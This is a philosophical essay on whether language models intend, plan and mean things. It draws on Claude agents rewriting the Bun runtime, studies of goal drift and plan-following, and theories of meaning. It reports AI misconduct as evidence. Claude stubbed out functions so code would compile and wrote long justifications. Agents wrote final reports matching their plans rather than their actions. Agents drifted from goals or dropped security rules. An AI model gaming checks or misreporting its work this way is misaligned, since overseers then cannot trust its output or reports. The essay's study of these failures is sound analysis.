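Anscombe's claim that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it is about what they know while they act, so choice blindness need not refute it. A participant who points at the left-hand photograph knows that he is pointing at it, but a few seconds later he is wrong about which face was on it. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted if they had reached it by the wrong movement. This suggests that people can keep better track of what they do than of what they get, which fits Anscombe's view quite well.

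Choice blindness is a bigger problem for using her question "Why?" as a test. If the man with the shopping list came home with margarine and sincerely explained why he had wanted it, his answer would not be evidence that he had meant to buy it. A person or model that gives a fluent reason has accepted the question, but the reason may have nothing to do with what produced the action.

When Claude disowns "bread", it treats the word as the mistake, as Anscombe would require. If it does this by consulting its earlier activity, it has information about itself that a reader of the conversation lacks. But in the mechanism Lindsey proposes, the model compares the word with its earlier predictions, which is more like checking a receipt against a shopping list than knowing what you are buying as you buy it. The comparison also happens after the word appears, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude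 knows what it is writing as it writes.

### Whether intention requires self-knowledge

A system can have this kind of access without intending anything. A weather program could log its forecasts and accurately report that it had not predicted today's rain, but it never intended the weather to be dry. Unlike a weather program's forecasts, a language model's predictions produce its words, so the state Claude consults might be an intention, but being able to consult it doesn't make it one.

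It also seems possible to intend something without being able to report it accurately. The participants who defended the wrong face had still meant to choose the other one. A toddler building a tower can intend to put the red brick on top long before she can answer questions about her intentions. Anscombe's defenders could say that the toddler knows what she is doing but can't express it. That is plausible, but then you can see that knowledge in how she builds, for instance when she takes off a blue brick and looks for the red one.

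An intention must be available to guide what its owner does next, but the owner need not be able to report it. Reports are only rather weak evidence of intention, since a model can be polite, guess from style or invent a reason. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference after text was inserted, without identifying that text as foreign, and at other times identified it but went along with it. Such a return may reflect a lasting tendency rather than an intention formed on that occasion. Even so, a model that returns a sentence to its earlier course gives better evidence of having meant something than one that only apologises for a word.

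## A program rewritten by an AI agent: whether an agent keeps to a plan

A language model that plans a rhyme has to keep to it for only eight or ten tokens. Keeping to a plan is harder in work that lasts for days, because there are many chances to forget the aim or replace it with an easier one. People now give such work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a command line, to work towards a goal over many steps.

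In May 2026, copies of Anthropic's model Claude rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, in 11 days while one engineer, Jarred Sumner, supervised them. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how the copies converted its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral judge of how well the rewrite went, but he is frank about the failures.

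### Who decided what

Sumner chose the aim of moving Bun from Zig to Rust. Programmers manage memory by hand in Zig, and their mistakes had been causing leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner also decided that Claude should translate the whole program at once, as literally as possible, and improve the code later.

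He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a file called PORTING.md. Rust code often has to state how long a piece of memory will be needed, which Zig code doesn't. Claude therefore went through Bun's data structures, proposed answers where this was hard to determine, and recorded them in another file, LIFETIMES.tsv. Other copies of Claude looked for faults in both files, and Sumner read over the results.

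After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448, with up to 64 copies working at once. Typically, one copy wrote some code, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner says that a copy that has written code "wants" it accepted, and he designed the reviews around that, though it may be only an as-if intention.

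Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, worked on both versions. Sumner merged the rewrite once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, and the team has since fixed them all.

### What happened when steps failed

Two minutes into the full translation, the copies began to interfere with one another. One ran a command that sets aside unfinished changes in the folder they shared, and another ran a command that discards them. Sumner had Claude add a rule to the instructions banning such commands, and the work resumed.

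Later, Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile. Claude removed errors by replacing the functions that contained them with stubs, which compile but don't do the function's job. It also wrote long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

One of the 19 faults came from a plan that nobody carried out. Claude had set the size of a block of memory to 64 and noted in a comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase supplied the proper value. Because the value stayed at 64, Bun could store only about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects reached the limit.

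Bratman's demand for consistency is hard to apply here because it is unclear what counts as the agent. Each copy that interfered with the others was doing something sensible for its own task. If the agent is the whole group, its plans conflicted until Sumner stepped in. If the agent is a single copy, probably no agent worked on the rewrite for all 11 days, since each copy handled a small part of it.

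Claude was often good at finding means to an end. When parts of the program depended on one another in circles, it worked out where the code should go, wrote this down and moved the code. That exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which copies of Claude divided up and fixed. But the stubs only helped get the program to compile. Someone who intended to produce a working program might also use a stub temporarily, but they would have to intend to come back to it.

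The files gave the project a good deal of stability because every copy started from the same answers instead of working out its own. But in the failures Sumner describes, he was usually the one who noticed that the plan needed changing and decided how to change it. Stability in Bratman's sense includes knowing when to reconsider a plan, and much of that judgment came from Sumner.

### Notes and blueprints

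A plan can belong to someone even if it is on paper and someone else drew it up. A builder who joins work on a half-finished house reads the blueprint, sees where the next wall goes, and intends to build it there, even though the architect chose the position.

Picking up a stranger's list in the street, though, would not make Anscombe's shopper intend to buy butter. The list is his plan if he treats it as settling what to buy, tries another shop when the first has no butter, and counts buying margarine as a mistake. Likewise, whether PORTING.md contained Claude's plan depends on how Claude used it. Several experiments have investigated how far written plans govern what agents do.

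Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which a coding agent, using one of four language models, tried to fix real software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, which seems a sensible use of a plan. Devstral-small reproduced bugs before fixing them even when the plan put reproduction after the fix. Without a plan, the agents still followed much of the standard one, presumably because of their training. So an agent can do what its plan prescribes without doing it because of the plan, just as Davidson's driver can have one reason to raise his arm but raise it for a different one.

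Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models. A person who had settled on a plan shouldn't need to be reminded of it every few minutes, although many people keep a checklist in view for a similar reason.

Writing an intention down does not ensure that an agent acts on it at the right time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested eight models in a simulated week in which they had to remember tasks, such as taking medicine at nine, during other activities. On a measure that penalises both missed tasks and false alarms, the models averaged 60.0%, rising to 62.8% when they kept a to-do list. The list mainly reduced false alarms. With it, the models carried out only 21 of 56 tasks announced on an earlier day, compared with 25 without it, though this difference is too small to mean much. Bun's forgotten stand-in seems to be a failure of the same kind, since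 the comment recorded the remaining work but nothing prompted anyone to do it.

Agents also depart from plans they wrote themselves. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 2,646 real coding sessions in which the agent had stated a plan. On average, agents skipped 27.7% of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change the code later when the agent had strayed further from its plan, so many of the departures may have been reasonable. Lucy Suchman argued in 1987 that people, too, use plans as resources without letting them control everything they do. More worryingly, the further agents strayed, the more their final reports resembled the plan instead of what they had done. The measure is coarse, since it sorts everything an agent does into six types of action, but the result is another reason not to rely on an agent's own account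 of whether it kept to its plan.

### Choice with commitment

To say whether an agent was right to abandon a plan, we need to know when a commitment may end. In 1990, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention as choice with commitment. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains, their definition is based on persistent goals. An agent has a persistent goal if:

- it believes that the goal has not yet been achieved;
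- it has chosen that the goal be achieved later; and
- it will not give up the goal until it believes either that it has achieved it or that it never can.

In Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done it, believing just before acting that it was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes doing the thing by accident. They also gave a less strict version, in which an agent may drop a goal when it no longer believes the reason for it holds. If Ana the potter is making a vase for a friend's wedding, she may stop when she learns that the wedding has been called off.

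By this definition, an agent that gives up a goal because something else caught its attention never intended it. Researchers call such a departure goal drift. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents run a simulated investment fund with a goal such as maximising profits. The agents then received news and messages from colleagues that favoured a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, but never an instruction to switch. All four 2024 models drifted to some extent, although the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens.

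In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that newer models kept to the goal under the same pressure for 30 steps. But when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, several carried on in the wrong direction, even though their instructions still stated the original goal. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the instructions halfway through to give the agent the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off consistently kept pursuing the old one.

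The models that inherited the drift dropped a goal they still had good reason to pursue, and the models that ignored the new instructions kept pursuing a goal after the reason for it was gone. Both mistakes could result from continuing the pattern of action already in the text. An agent that did this would look committed until someone changed something. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched goals correctly when it reasoned first, so reasoning may help models detect that a commitment has ended.

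It can be hard to tell drift from good judgement. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put a rule in a file of standing instructions and added code comments with arguments against it. When the rule favoured speed over a security check, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth of 12 tasks. The models generally gave up rules that went against security or privacy more readily than rules that protected either. Some of the comments were attributed to security reviewers or regulators. An engineer who read such a warning could reasonably reconsider the rule, though she would probably ask whoever wrote it before breaking it.

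Models also seem to settle on single actions while they reason. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that interrupted a model's reasoning at many points and forced it to answer. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through, after six changes on average, and almost always before the model stated a choice. This is closer to deciding than anything in the couplet experiments, where "rabbit" and "habit" were active together. But any series of changing preferences has a last change, so finding one doesn't show that the model would have resisted another. Better evidence is that the chance of a change between consecutive checks fell from 13% early in the reasoning to 2% near the end.

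### What a cache is for

Persistence doesn't show which results an agent is working for. Bratman's marathon runner keeps going to the finish and wears down his sneakers the whole way, but he isn't running to wear them down. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that separates aims from side effects. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome.

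Suppose a coding agent is working on a program that it values at 5. It could add a cache, which stores results so the program doesn't have to calculate them again. The extra speed would raise the value to 10, but the extra memory use would lower it by 2. The program is worth 10 − 2 = 8 with the cache and 5 without it, so the agent adds the cache. To find out what the agent intended, we recalculate the value of leaving the cache out as if some of the cache's effects would happen anyway.

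| What would happen anyway | Value without the cache | At least 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | No |
| The extra speed | 10 | Yes |
| The memory cost | 5 − 2 = 3 | No |
| Both | 10 − 2 = 8 | Yes |

The formal condition is

expected value of the agent's choice ≤ expected value of an alternative, with the outcomes in question fixed as the agent's choice would have made them

The condition holds for speed, since 8 ≤ 10, so the agent intended the extra speed. It fails for the extra memory use, since 8 is more than 3. But it also holds for the two together, since 8 ≤ 8, which would make the memory use intended as well. Ward and colleagues avoid that result by requiring the set of outcomes to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it meets the condition. Speed alone meets the condition, so the memory use is a side effect.

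A minimal set can still contain more than one outcome. Suppose the cache had two separate benefits worth 3 each, so that the program with the cache was worth 5 + 3 + 3 − 2 = 9. If one benefit were guaranteed anyway, the program without the cache would be worth 8, which is still less than 9. It would take both guarantees to raise its worth above 9, to 11, so the agent intended both benefits. The full definition applies a similar rule to the circumstances in which an outcome occurs, so that an agent doesn't count as intending something that luck would have brought about anyway.

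Applied to Bun, the definition suggests that Claude used stubs with the intention of making the program compile, and that the missing functions were a side effect. If the program had been certain to compile without stubs, Claude would have had no reason to use them.

We usually can't observe an agent's values directly, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. They told GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended for an ambulance to come.

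The test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated some instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence alerted it to what the instructions were for. A thermostat also passes the test, because it stops heating a room that is going to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and think it better suits systems that behave more like rational agents. They also define the intention with which an agent acts, rather than its intentions for the future, so an agent could meet their definition without the commitment that Cohen and Levesque require.

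### A key without a door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a goal both in an agent's behaviour and inside the model. The agent, which used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, could see the whole of a walled grid and had to find its way to a goal square. It chose a best possible move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

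In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Removing the door is close to the behavioural test that Ward and colleagues propose, because the way is then open even without the key. The agent usually left the key alone in this case, which suggests that it had mostly been fetching the key as a means of getting past the door. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it still sometimes took the key because of its training, since keys usually matter in games.

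Probes inside the model identified the contents of about 70% of the squares, enough for a rough map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were best according to this map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the map, so the agent may often have been pursuing its goal with a wrong idea of where things were. But on an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so we would expect some of this agreement by chance.

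The probes also found signs of a plan. The best probe predicted the next move 41.5% of the time from activity before the model reasoned, and 66.5% of the time from activity afterwards. From activity before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves in only 7.3% of cases, though random guessing would do so in 0.1%. As with the couplets, being able to read something inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. When the researchers inserted activity from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place, the agent's moves changed only if the activity was inserted at every layer at once. The evidence that an internal state steers this agent is therefore weaker than the evidence about "rabbit" in Claude, even though the agent's behaviour fits a goal quite well.

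### Copying and creating

When Claude began work, the old version of Bun already determined almost everything the new one should do. Collingwood would have called this craft, since the result was known in advance. An intention to copy can be extremely specific even if the maker hasn't thought of any of the details. For example, a clerk who knows no Latin can intend to reproduce every letter of a Latin page.

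Having an original to copy also makes it easier to keep to a plan. A copy of Claude that had strayed from the plan could look at the Zig code again or run the tests. Ruth could check her couplet only against her own sense of what it should say, which changed as she wrote. She set out to write about a stopped clock and ended up writing about a family who would not wind it. A simple measure of goal drift would count this change against her, although it made the poem good. In open-ended work, the only way to tell drift from discovery is to ask whether the maker had a reason for the change.

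Even for a faithful rewrite, Claude had to decide for itself how long many pieces of memory would be needed, because the Zig code didn't specify this. Other copies of Claude then worked from its answers for days. Sumner intended there to be answers, but he can't have had most of the particular ones in mind, so they are probably the best candidates in the project for specific intentions of Claude's own. Researchers could test this by changing an entry in LIFETIMES.tsv so that it no longer fitted the code. A copy that merely followed the file would use the wrong answer, whereas one committed to the file's purpose would notice the conflict and correct the entry.

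## A drawing whose parts the model names: genuine attitudes or the appearance of them

The entries that Claude wrote in LIFETIMES.tsv were about code that people had written first. A language model can also make something new and then talk about it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, propose a task in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, invents names for its parts and uses the names to describe it. They did not run the task, but expected models to succeed at it. Such a drawing might look like this:

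```
     ___
    /
   |
 __|__
|     |
|_   _|
```

Suppose a model draws this, calls the hook on top "Wimble" and the gap in the base "Oska", and adds that Wimble stands right above Oska. "Wimble" then seems to refer to the hook. When people name something, the name refers to it because they intend it to. If the model intends nothing, the connection between the name and the hook needs another explanation.

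### New sentences and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without meaning anything by it. A photocopied page from a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did, even if the page blew into the copier by accident.

Lederman and Mahowald show that this comparison can even explain how meaningful new sentences are produced. They imagine a program that swaps the names in sentences at random and turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The resulting sentence is false and perhaps new, but it is meaningful because its words and structure come from human writing. They think that language models could produce meaningful new sentences in a similar way, so new sentences alone are not evidence of intention.

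New names are harder to explain. Nobody in the training text used "Wimble" for this hook, because the hook did not exist. Even if "Oska" is somebody's surname, that doesn't connect it with the gap. In a simpler task, Lederman and Mahowald had GPT-4 pick a historical person, make up a name for them and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre. The drawing is a better example because the training text has many references to Robespierre but none to the hook.

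On a standard theory of names, from the philosopher Saul Kripke, a description introduces a name only if somebody intends to use the name for the thing described. Anyone who denies that models have intentions therefore needs a different theory of how names begin. On such a theory, the sentence "Wimble is the hook on top" might give "Wimble" its meaning simply because "the hook on top" already has one.

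### Whose intention it could be

People might supply the missing intention at several points, and Lederman and Mahowald find a problem with each:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** Their ratings push a model towards what people want. But models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful, and could probably do the task too.
- **The model's creators.** A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the reading refers to that temperature because the makers intended such readings to. But suppose two teams build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
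- **The user.** Ana may intend the names she gets to stand for parts of the drawing. But a machine that generates random prompts could produce the same request by luck, and the model would give the same answer.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising suggestion. However, a reader can understand "Shakespeare was born in 1564" equally well whether a person or the wind wrote it in the sand, and only the person's sentence seems to mean anything. Requiring that readers could learn something from the words excludes the wind, but it lets in a frog that has evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before a rainy day.

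These examples show that no one group of people explains every case, but people's intentions may still explain the ordinary ones. If a factory machine stamps a serial number on each vase, the number refers to that vase because the factory's owners set up the system, even though nobody chose the number. Ana's request could give "Wimble" its reference in the same way. It is much less obvious that a name refers to anything when it comes from a random prompt given to a model that nobody built for conversation. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the view that the invented names are meaningless. They conclude only that the names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, which seems about right.

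### The ant and Churchill

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagines an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and did not intend to depict anything. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald compare strings of words that form a sentence by chance to sand dunes and ants in the sand.

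The model's use of "Wimble" is not luck of this kind, because it depends on the drawing. If the hook had been at the side of the box, the model would probably have described Wimble differently, and if Ana asks it to close Oska, it can redraw the box without the gap. The ant, by contrast, would have walked the same way if Churchill had never been born. This dependence rules out luck but doesn't establish an intention, since the frog's croaks have the same sort of dependence on the weather.

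Putnam thought that words and images in the mind, like lines in the sand, do not refer to anything just by being what they are. Finding a state inside the model that becomes active whenever it mentions Wimble would therefore not explain what makes that state about the hook.

### What a genuine attitude requires

Whether the model intends "Wimble" to name the hook depends partly on what intentions are. The main theories differ over how much more than the right behaviour it takes to have an attitude such as a belief or an intention. The last row of the table describes the philosopher John Searle's view.

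| View | What a genuine attitude requires | What it implies about "Wimble" |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Supposing that the system has the attitude predicts its behaviour well, and no other practical method does as well | The model intends the name if supposing so helps to predict what it writes and draws |
| Dispositional | A tendency to respond suitably in many different situations | The model intends the name if it would go on using it for the hook, correct a user who swapped the names, and so on |
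| Representational | An internal state with the right content and the right effects | The model intends the name if a state linking it to the hook guides the writing |
| Representational, based on function | Such a state, which also has the job of carrying that content | The answer depends on what gave the state its job |
| Consciousness-based | A conscious state, or one that could become conscious | The model intends nothing unless it can be conscious |
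| Searle's | More than running a program, such as the causal powers of a brain | Running the program does not give the model an intention, however well it behaves |

### Where Balzac was married

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do, as Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?*. We can work from the laws of physics, from what the system was designed to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Using physics is hopeless for a language model because it has billions of parameters. We can predict from its design that it will give a suitable answer, but not which one.

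Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, whether he was in Rome that day, where his bride was, and where Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married. All the answers fitted the belief that he was married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. (In another trial, ChatGPT said Paris.) Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted the first set of answers without supposing that ChatGPT believed the wedding was in Berdychiv. Similarly, if we suppose that the model means the hook by "Wimble", we can predict that it will say Wimble would land near Oska if it fell straight down.

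For Dennett, an as-if intention that yields good enough predictions *is* an intention. The theory has some safeguards against the common objection that this is too easy. Lederman and Mahowald point out that ELIZA, an early chatbot that fooled some of its users, does not qualify, because knowing that it works from a table of stock replies lets us predict its answers, including its mistakes, better than attributing intentions to it does. Dennett also warned against attributing more than the predictions need. According to Frankish, he was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple believer, but only of "the something is too something", not of anything about rooms or temperatures, since it can't tell them from other things.

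That warning matters for the drawing because much of what the model says about Wimble would be just as predictable if it merely believed that "Wimble" was the name of the hook. An intention to call the hook Wimble should make a further difference to its behavior. If Ana carelessly called the hook "the crank", a model with that intention would keep the name or ask whether she wanted to change it, whereas a model that was only continuing the conversation might start saying "crank" without comment. The same behavior would count as evidence on dispositional theories, which differ from Dennett's mainly in that the tendency is enough by itself for an intention, whether or not anyone could use it to make predictions.

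### The chat game

Frankish accepts that language models have millions of beliefs but thinks they have hardly any desires. On Dennett's approach, a system has the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People need food, safety and one another's help, so they want to inform, warn and persuade. A language model has no needs that informing Ana would satisfy.

Like a language model, a chess computer has no needs, but we can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to play chess. Frankish proposes that a language model likewise wants to play the "chat game", in which the player receives text and must produce replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. He thinks this is the only type of intentional action models perform, so they don't assert, advise or apologise. On his account, ChatGPT was making a move in the game when it wrote that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

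This conclusion still leaves room for specific intentions. Frankish allows that a model has further desires that serve the game, including desires to produce the particular text a move requires. The model could therefore want to call the hook Wimble, much as a chess computer can want to take a bishop, but it would not be trying to *tell* Ana anything.

Frankish also explains why people aren't merely playing the chat game. What they say fits a great deal of their other behaviour, and we have to attribute more desires to them to make sense of it all. In 2024, this was a reasonable way to separate people from chatbots. But an AI agent that writes "I'll fix this error" and then edits the file also acts outside the conversation in a way that fits what it says. By Frankish's test, we may now have to attribute more desires to some agents too, even though they have no biological needs.

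A remark may also fall between asserting and merely playing. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Williams and Tim Bayne argue for a category of proto-assertion, based on how the ability to assert develops, and they think chatbots belong in it. The model's remark that Wimble stands above Oska might be a proto-assertion, which would explain why both "it told Ana where the hook is" and "it told her nothing" sound partly wrong.

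### Representations and what they are for

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat representing the world and being disposed to act as separate requirements for having beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that language models meet the first because they have internal states that carry information about the world, affect what the models write, support reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and arose through training, which is a process of selection. These are the conditions that the leading theories of representation set, apart from those that appeal to conscious experience, which Goldstein and Levinstein leave aside.

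Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. In one study they discuss, ChatGPT played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An older version of ChatGPT made more generous proposals after playing the second role. Coding agents are better evidence, because they divide a goal into parts, write a plan and try something else when a step fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set these agents' goals, that each session usually starts without memories of earlier ones, and that training, hidden instructions and users' requests push an agent toward different behavior. They conclude that the evidence is suggestive but not decisive.

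These doubts affect lasting desires more than an intention about one drawing. Someone with severe amnesia can intend to call a hook Wimble for the next ten minutes, and people also act on motives that aren't fully consistent. An intention about the drawing requires a state that links the name with the hook and keeps guiding the model's words and lines. Goldstein and Levinstein think representational theories make such questions easier to settle, because researchers have complete access to what happens inside a model.

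Theories based on function also require the state to have the function of representing the hook. If a state's function comes from its history, as the heart's does, training could give a model's states functions. Training never rewarded the model for keeping track of this hook, but it probably rewarded keeping track of whatever a new name stands for, because novels and news stories are full of names new to the reader.

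*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that the function of a model's internal parts comes from what people use the model for. The abstract compares these parts to the minerals that made Roman concrete resistant to seawater. The Romans didn't know the minerals were there, but the minerals still had a function because they helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. If Ana uses the model to draw and label pictures, a state that helps it keep "Wimble" attached to the hook has the function of doing so.

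This theory is about what gives a state its *content*, and a person's own attitude can have content that comes from other people. Ruth's word "key" gets its meaning from how other English speakers use it, but she still intended to end her couplet on it. The theory therefore doesn't show that the model's intention, if it has one, is merely derived from Ana's.

### Following rules in a room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rule book for answering questions written in Chinese. By matching shapes according to the rules, he gives answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, or for meaning something by one's words. The man could also follow rules that made him draw a hook and write a Chinese name next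 to it, without knowing that he had named anything.

The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. But if a second set of beliefs and intentions depended on the rules in his head, we would not expect him to know about it, so his sincere "I don't understand Chinese" is weak evidence that nothing in the system understands it.

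Experiments on models can't settle this dispute. If researchers found a state that linked "Wimble" to the hook and guided every later mention of it, Searle could say they had found another rule for handling symbols. He called the brain a machine and did not think only living things can have minds. But he gave no test for the causal powers he thought a brain has and a program lacks, so it is unclear what evidence about a computer could have changed his mind.

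Other philosophers think that attitudes depend on consciousness. An intention doesn't have to be conscious all the time, since Ana still intends to go to Saturday's fair while she is asleep, but Searle required that an unconscious attitude be able to become conscious. If he is right, a model that could never be conscious has no intentions, however stable and useful its internal states are.

IAI's *There's no such thing as AI art* argues that if creativity requires consciousness and AI lacks consciousness, then AI is not creative, and that if art requires creativity, AI can't produce it. The reasoning is valid, but each premise needs its own defence. Lederman and Mahowald think we can credit a system with attitudes without claiming that it is conscious, and they note that on many views spiders and fish have beliefs and desires.

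### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a more sweeping conclusion than Frankish. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, that language models lack these intentions, and that their outputs are therefore meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a speaker called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean the equipment. Yet most people would call what she said false, so her intention seems to settle which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else in another language.

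They describe the intention as implicit, so it need not be a conscious thought about meaning. They say it consists in a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker says. If Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she means the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have anything similar, partly because a model stores "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, later layers take account of the earlier words, so "bat" can have different internal states in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. In the couplet experiments, the "rabbit" features seem partly to encode the animal, and they led Claude to write the word. That looks quite like an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it. They could reply that the features encode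 only which words tend to occur together, and that training gives models beliefs only about those patterns. But this reply infers what a model represents from the task it was trained on, which is the redescription fallacy again.

Their point about randomness is harder to answer. Sita may choose among several wordings, but they all express what she believes. A model that picks tokens partly at random may give one answer to a question today and an incompatible one tomorrow. This hardly matters for a name, since a couple can draw their baby's name from a hat and still intend the child to have it. It matters more if the model says Wimble is above Oska in one run and below it in the next, because it is then doubtful that either sentence expresses anything the model was settled on.

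Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen also reply that a model's words can have meanings without any specific intention, because the model got them from a community that already used them. For example, someone who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano except one false sentence on a website can still talk about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. In Kripke's example, a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, so he isn't talking about the emperor when he uses it for his pet. In any case, Mandelkern and Linzen's reply can't explain "Wimble", which has no earlier use to borrow.

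If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, Ana can still learn where the hook is by reading the model's description, since they accept that people gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what models write. It also wouldn't follow that models have no intentions of any kind. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a person who says French sentences aloud without knowing any French. He clearly has a mind, even though the sentences may not mean anything when he says them.

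### The model and the characters it plays

Suppose Ana asks the model to answer as a vain architect, and in that role it names the hook "Bernard's Triumph", after the architect. The architect intends to impress people, but it is less clear that the model does. Andreas suggests that a model represents the intentions of a likely author. If so, the model could represent the architect's vanity without being vain. A sceptic might say that all of a chatbot's apparent intentions are like this, including those of the polite assistant it plays by default.

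Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related worry, that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which they consider potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have attitudes. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that the one that plays chess with Ana has no interest in the poem that another wrote for her the day before. The intention to call the hook Wimble would then belong to something that exists only for one conversation. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind all the performances. The intention would then belong to something more lasting, but it would be an intention about how to please Ana.

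In *Machine art or machine artists?*, Linson retells Dennett's story of a machine that writes novels but has no consciousness. Dennett then imagines a robot version that tells a first-person story matching what happens to it. When someone locks it in a closet, it says that it is locked in the closet. Dennett saw no reason to call this story fiction. Linson objects that what the robot's words count as depends on the context, as it does when an actor speaks on stage, and on how the robot works.

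If an actress playing a painter paints a real picture during the performance, the painter's wish to win a prize is fictional, but the actress intends the brush strokes. Likewise, the architect's vanity may be part of a fiction, but the hook on Ana's screen and its name are real. If anything intends them, it must be something that is actually operating, such as the model or the agent in this conversation. Calling the assistant a character therefore gives reason to doubt the motives it professes, but much less reason to doubt that something was aiming to produce the drawing.

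### Identical red squares

Linson asks whether two identical works give us a reason to attribute identical intentions to their makers. His main example comes from the philosopher Arthur Danto, who imagined an exhibition of red squares that look exactly alike. Because the squares have different origins, one is a historical painting, another a landscape, another a still life, and one is not art at all.

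The same applies to words and tunes. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a twentieth-century writer called Pierre Menard composes passages that match *Don Quixote* word for word, and a critic finds them far richer than the original. Linson adds a case, adapted from Dennett, in which someone finds a piece by Bach that opens with the tune of "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer". Bach could not have been alluding to the song, because nobody had written it yet. A robot that generates melodies at random could not be alluding to it either, but we would know this from how the robot works.

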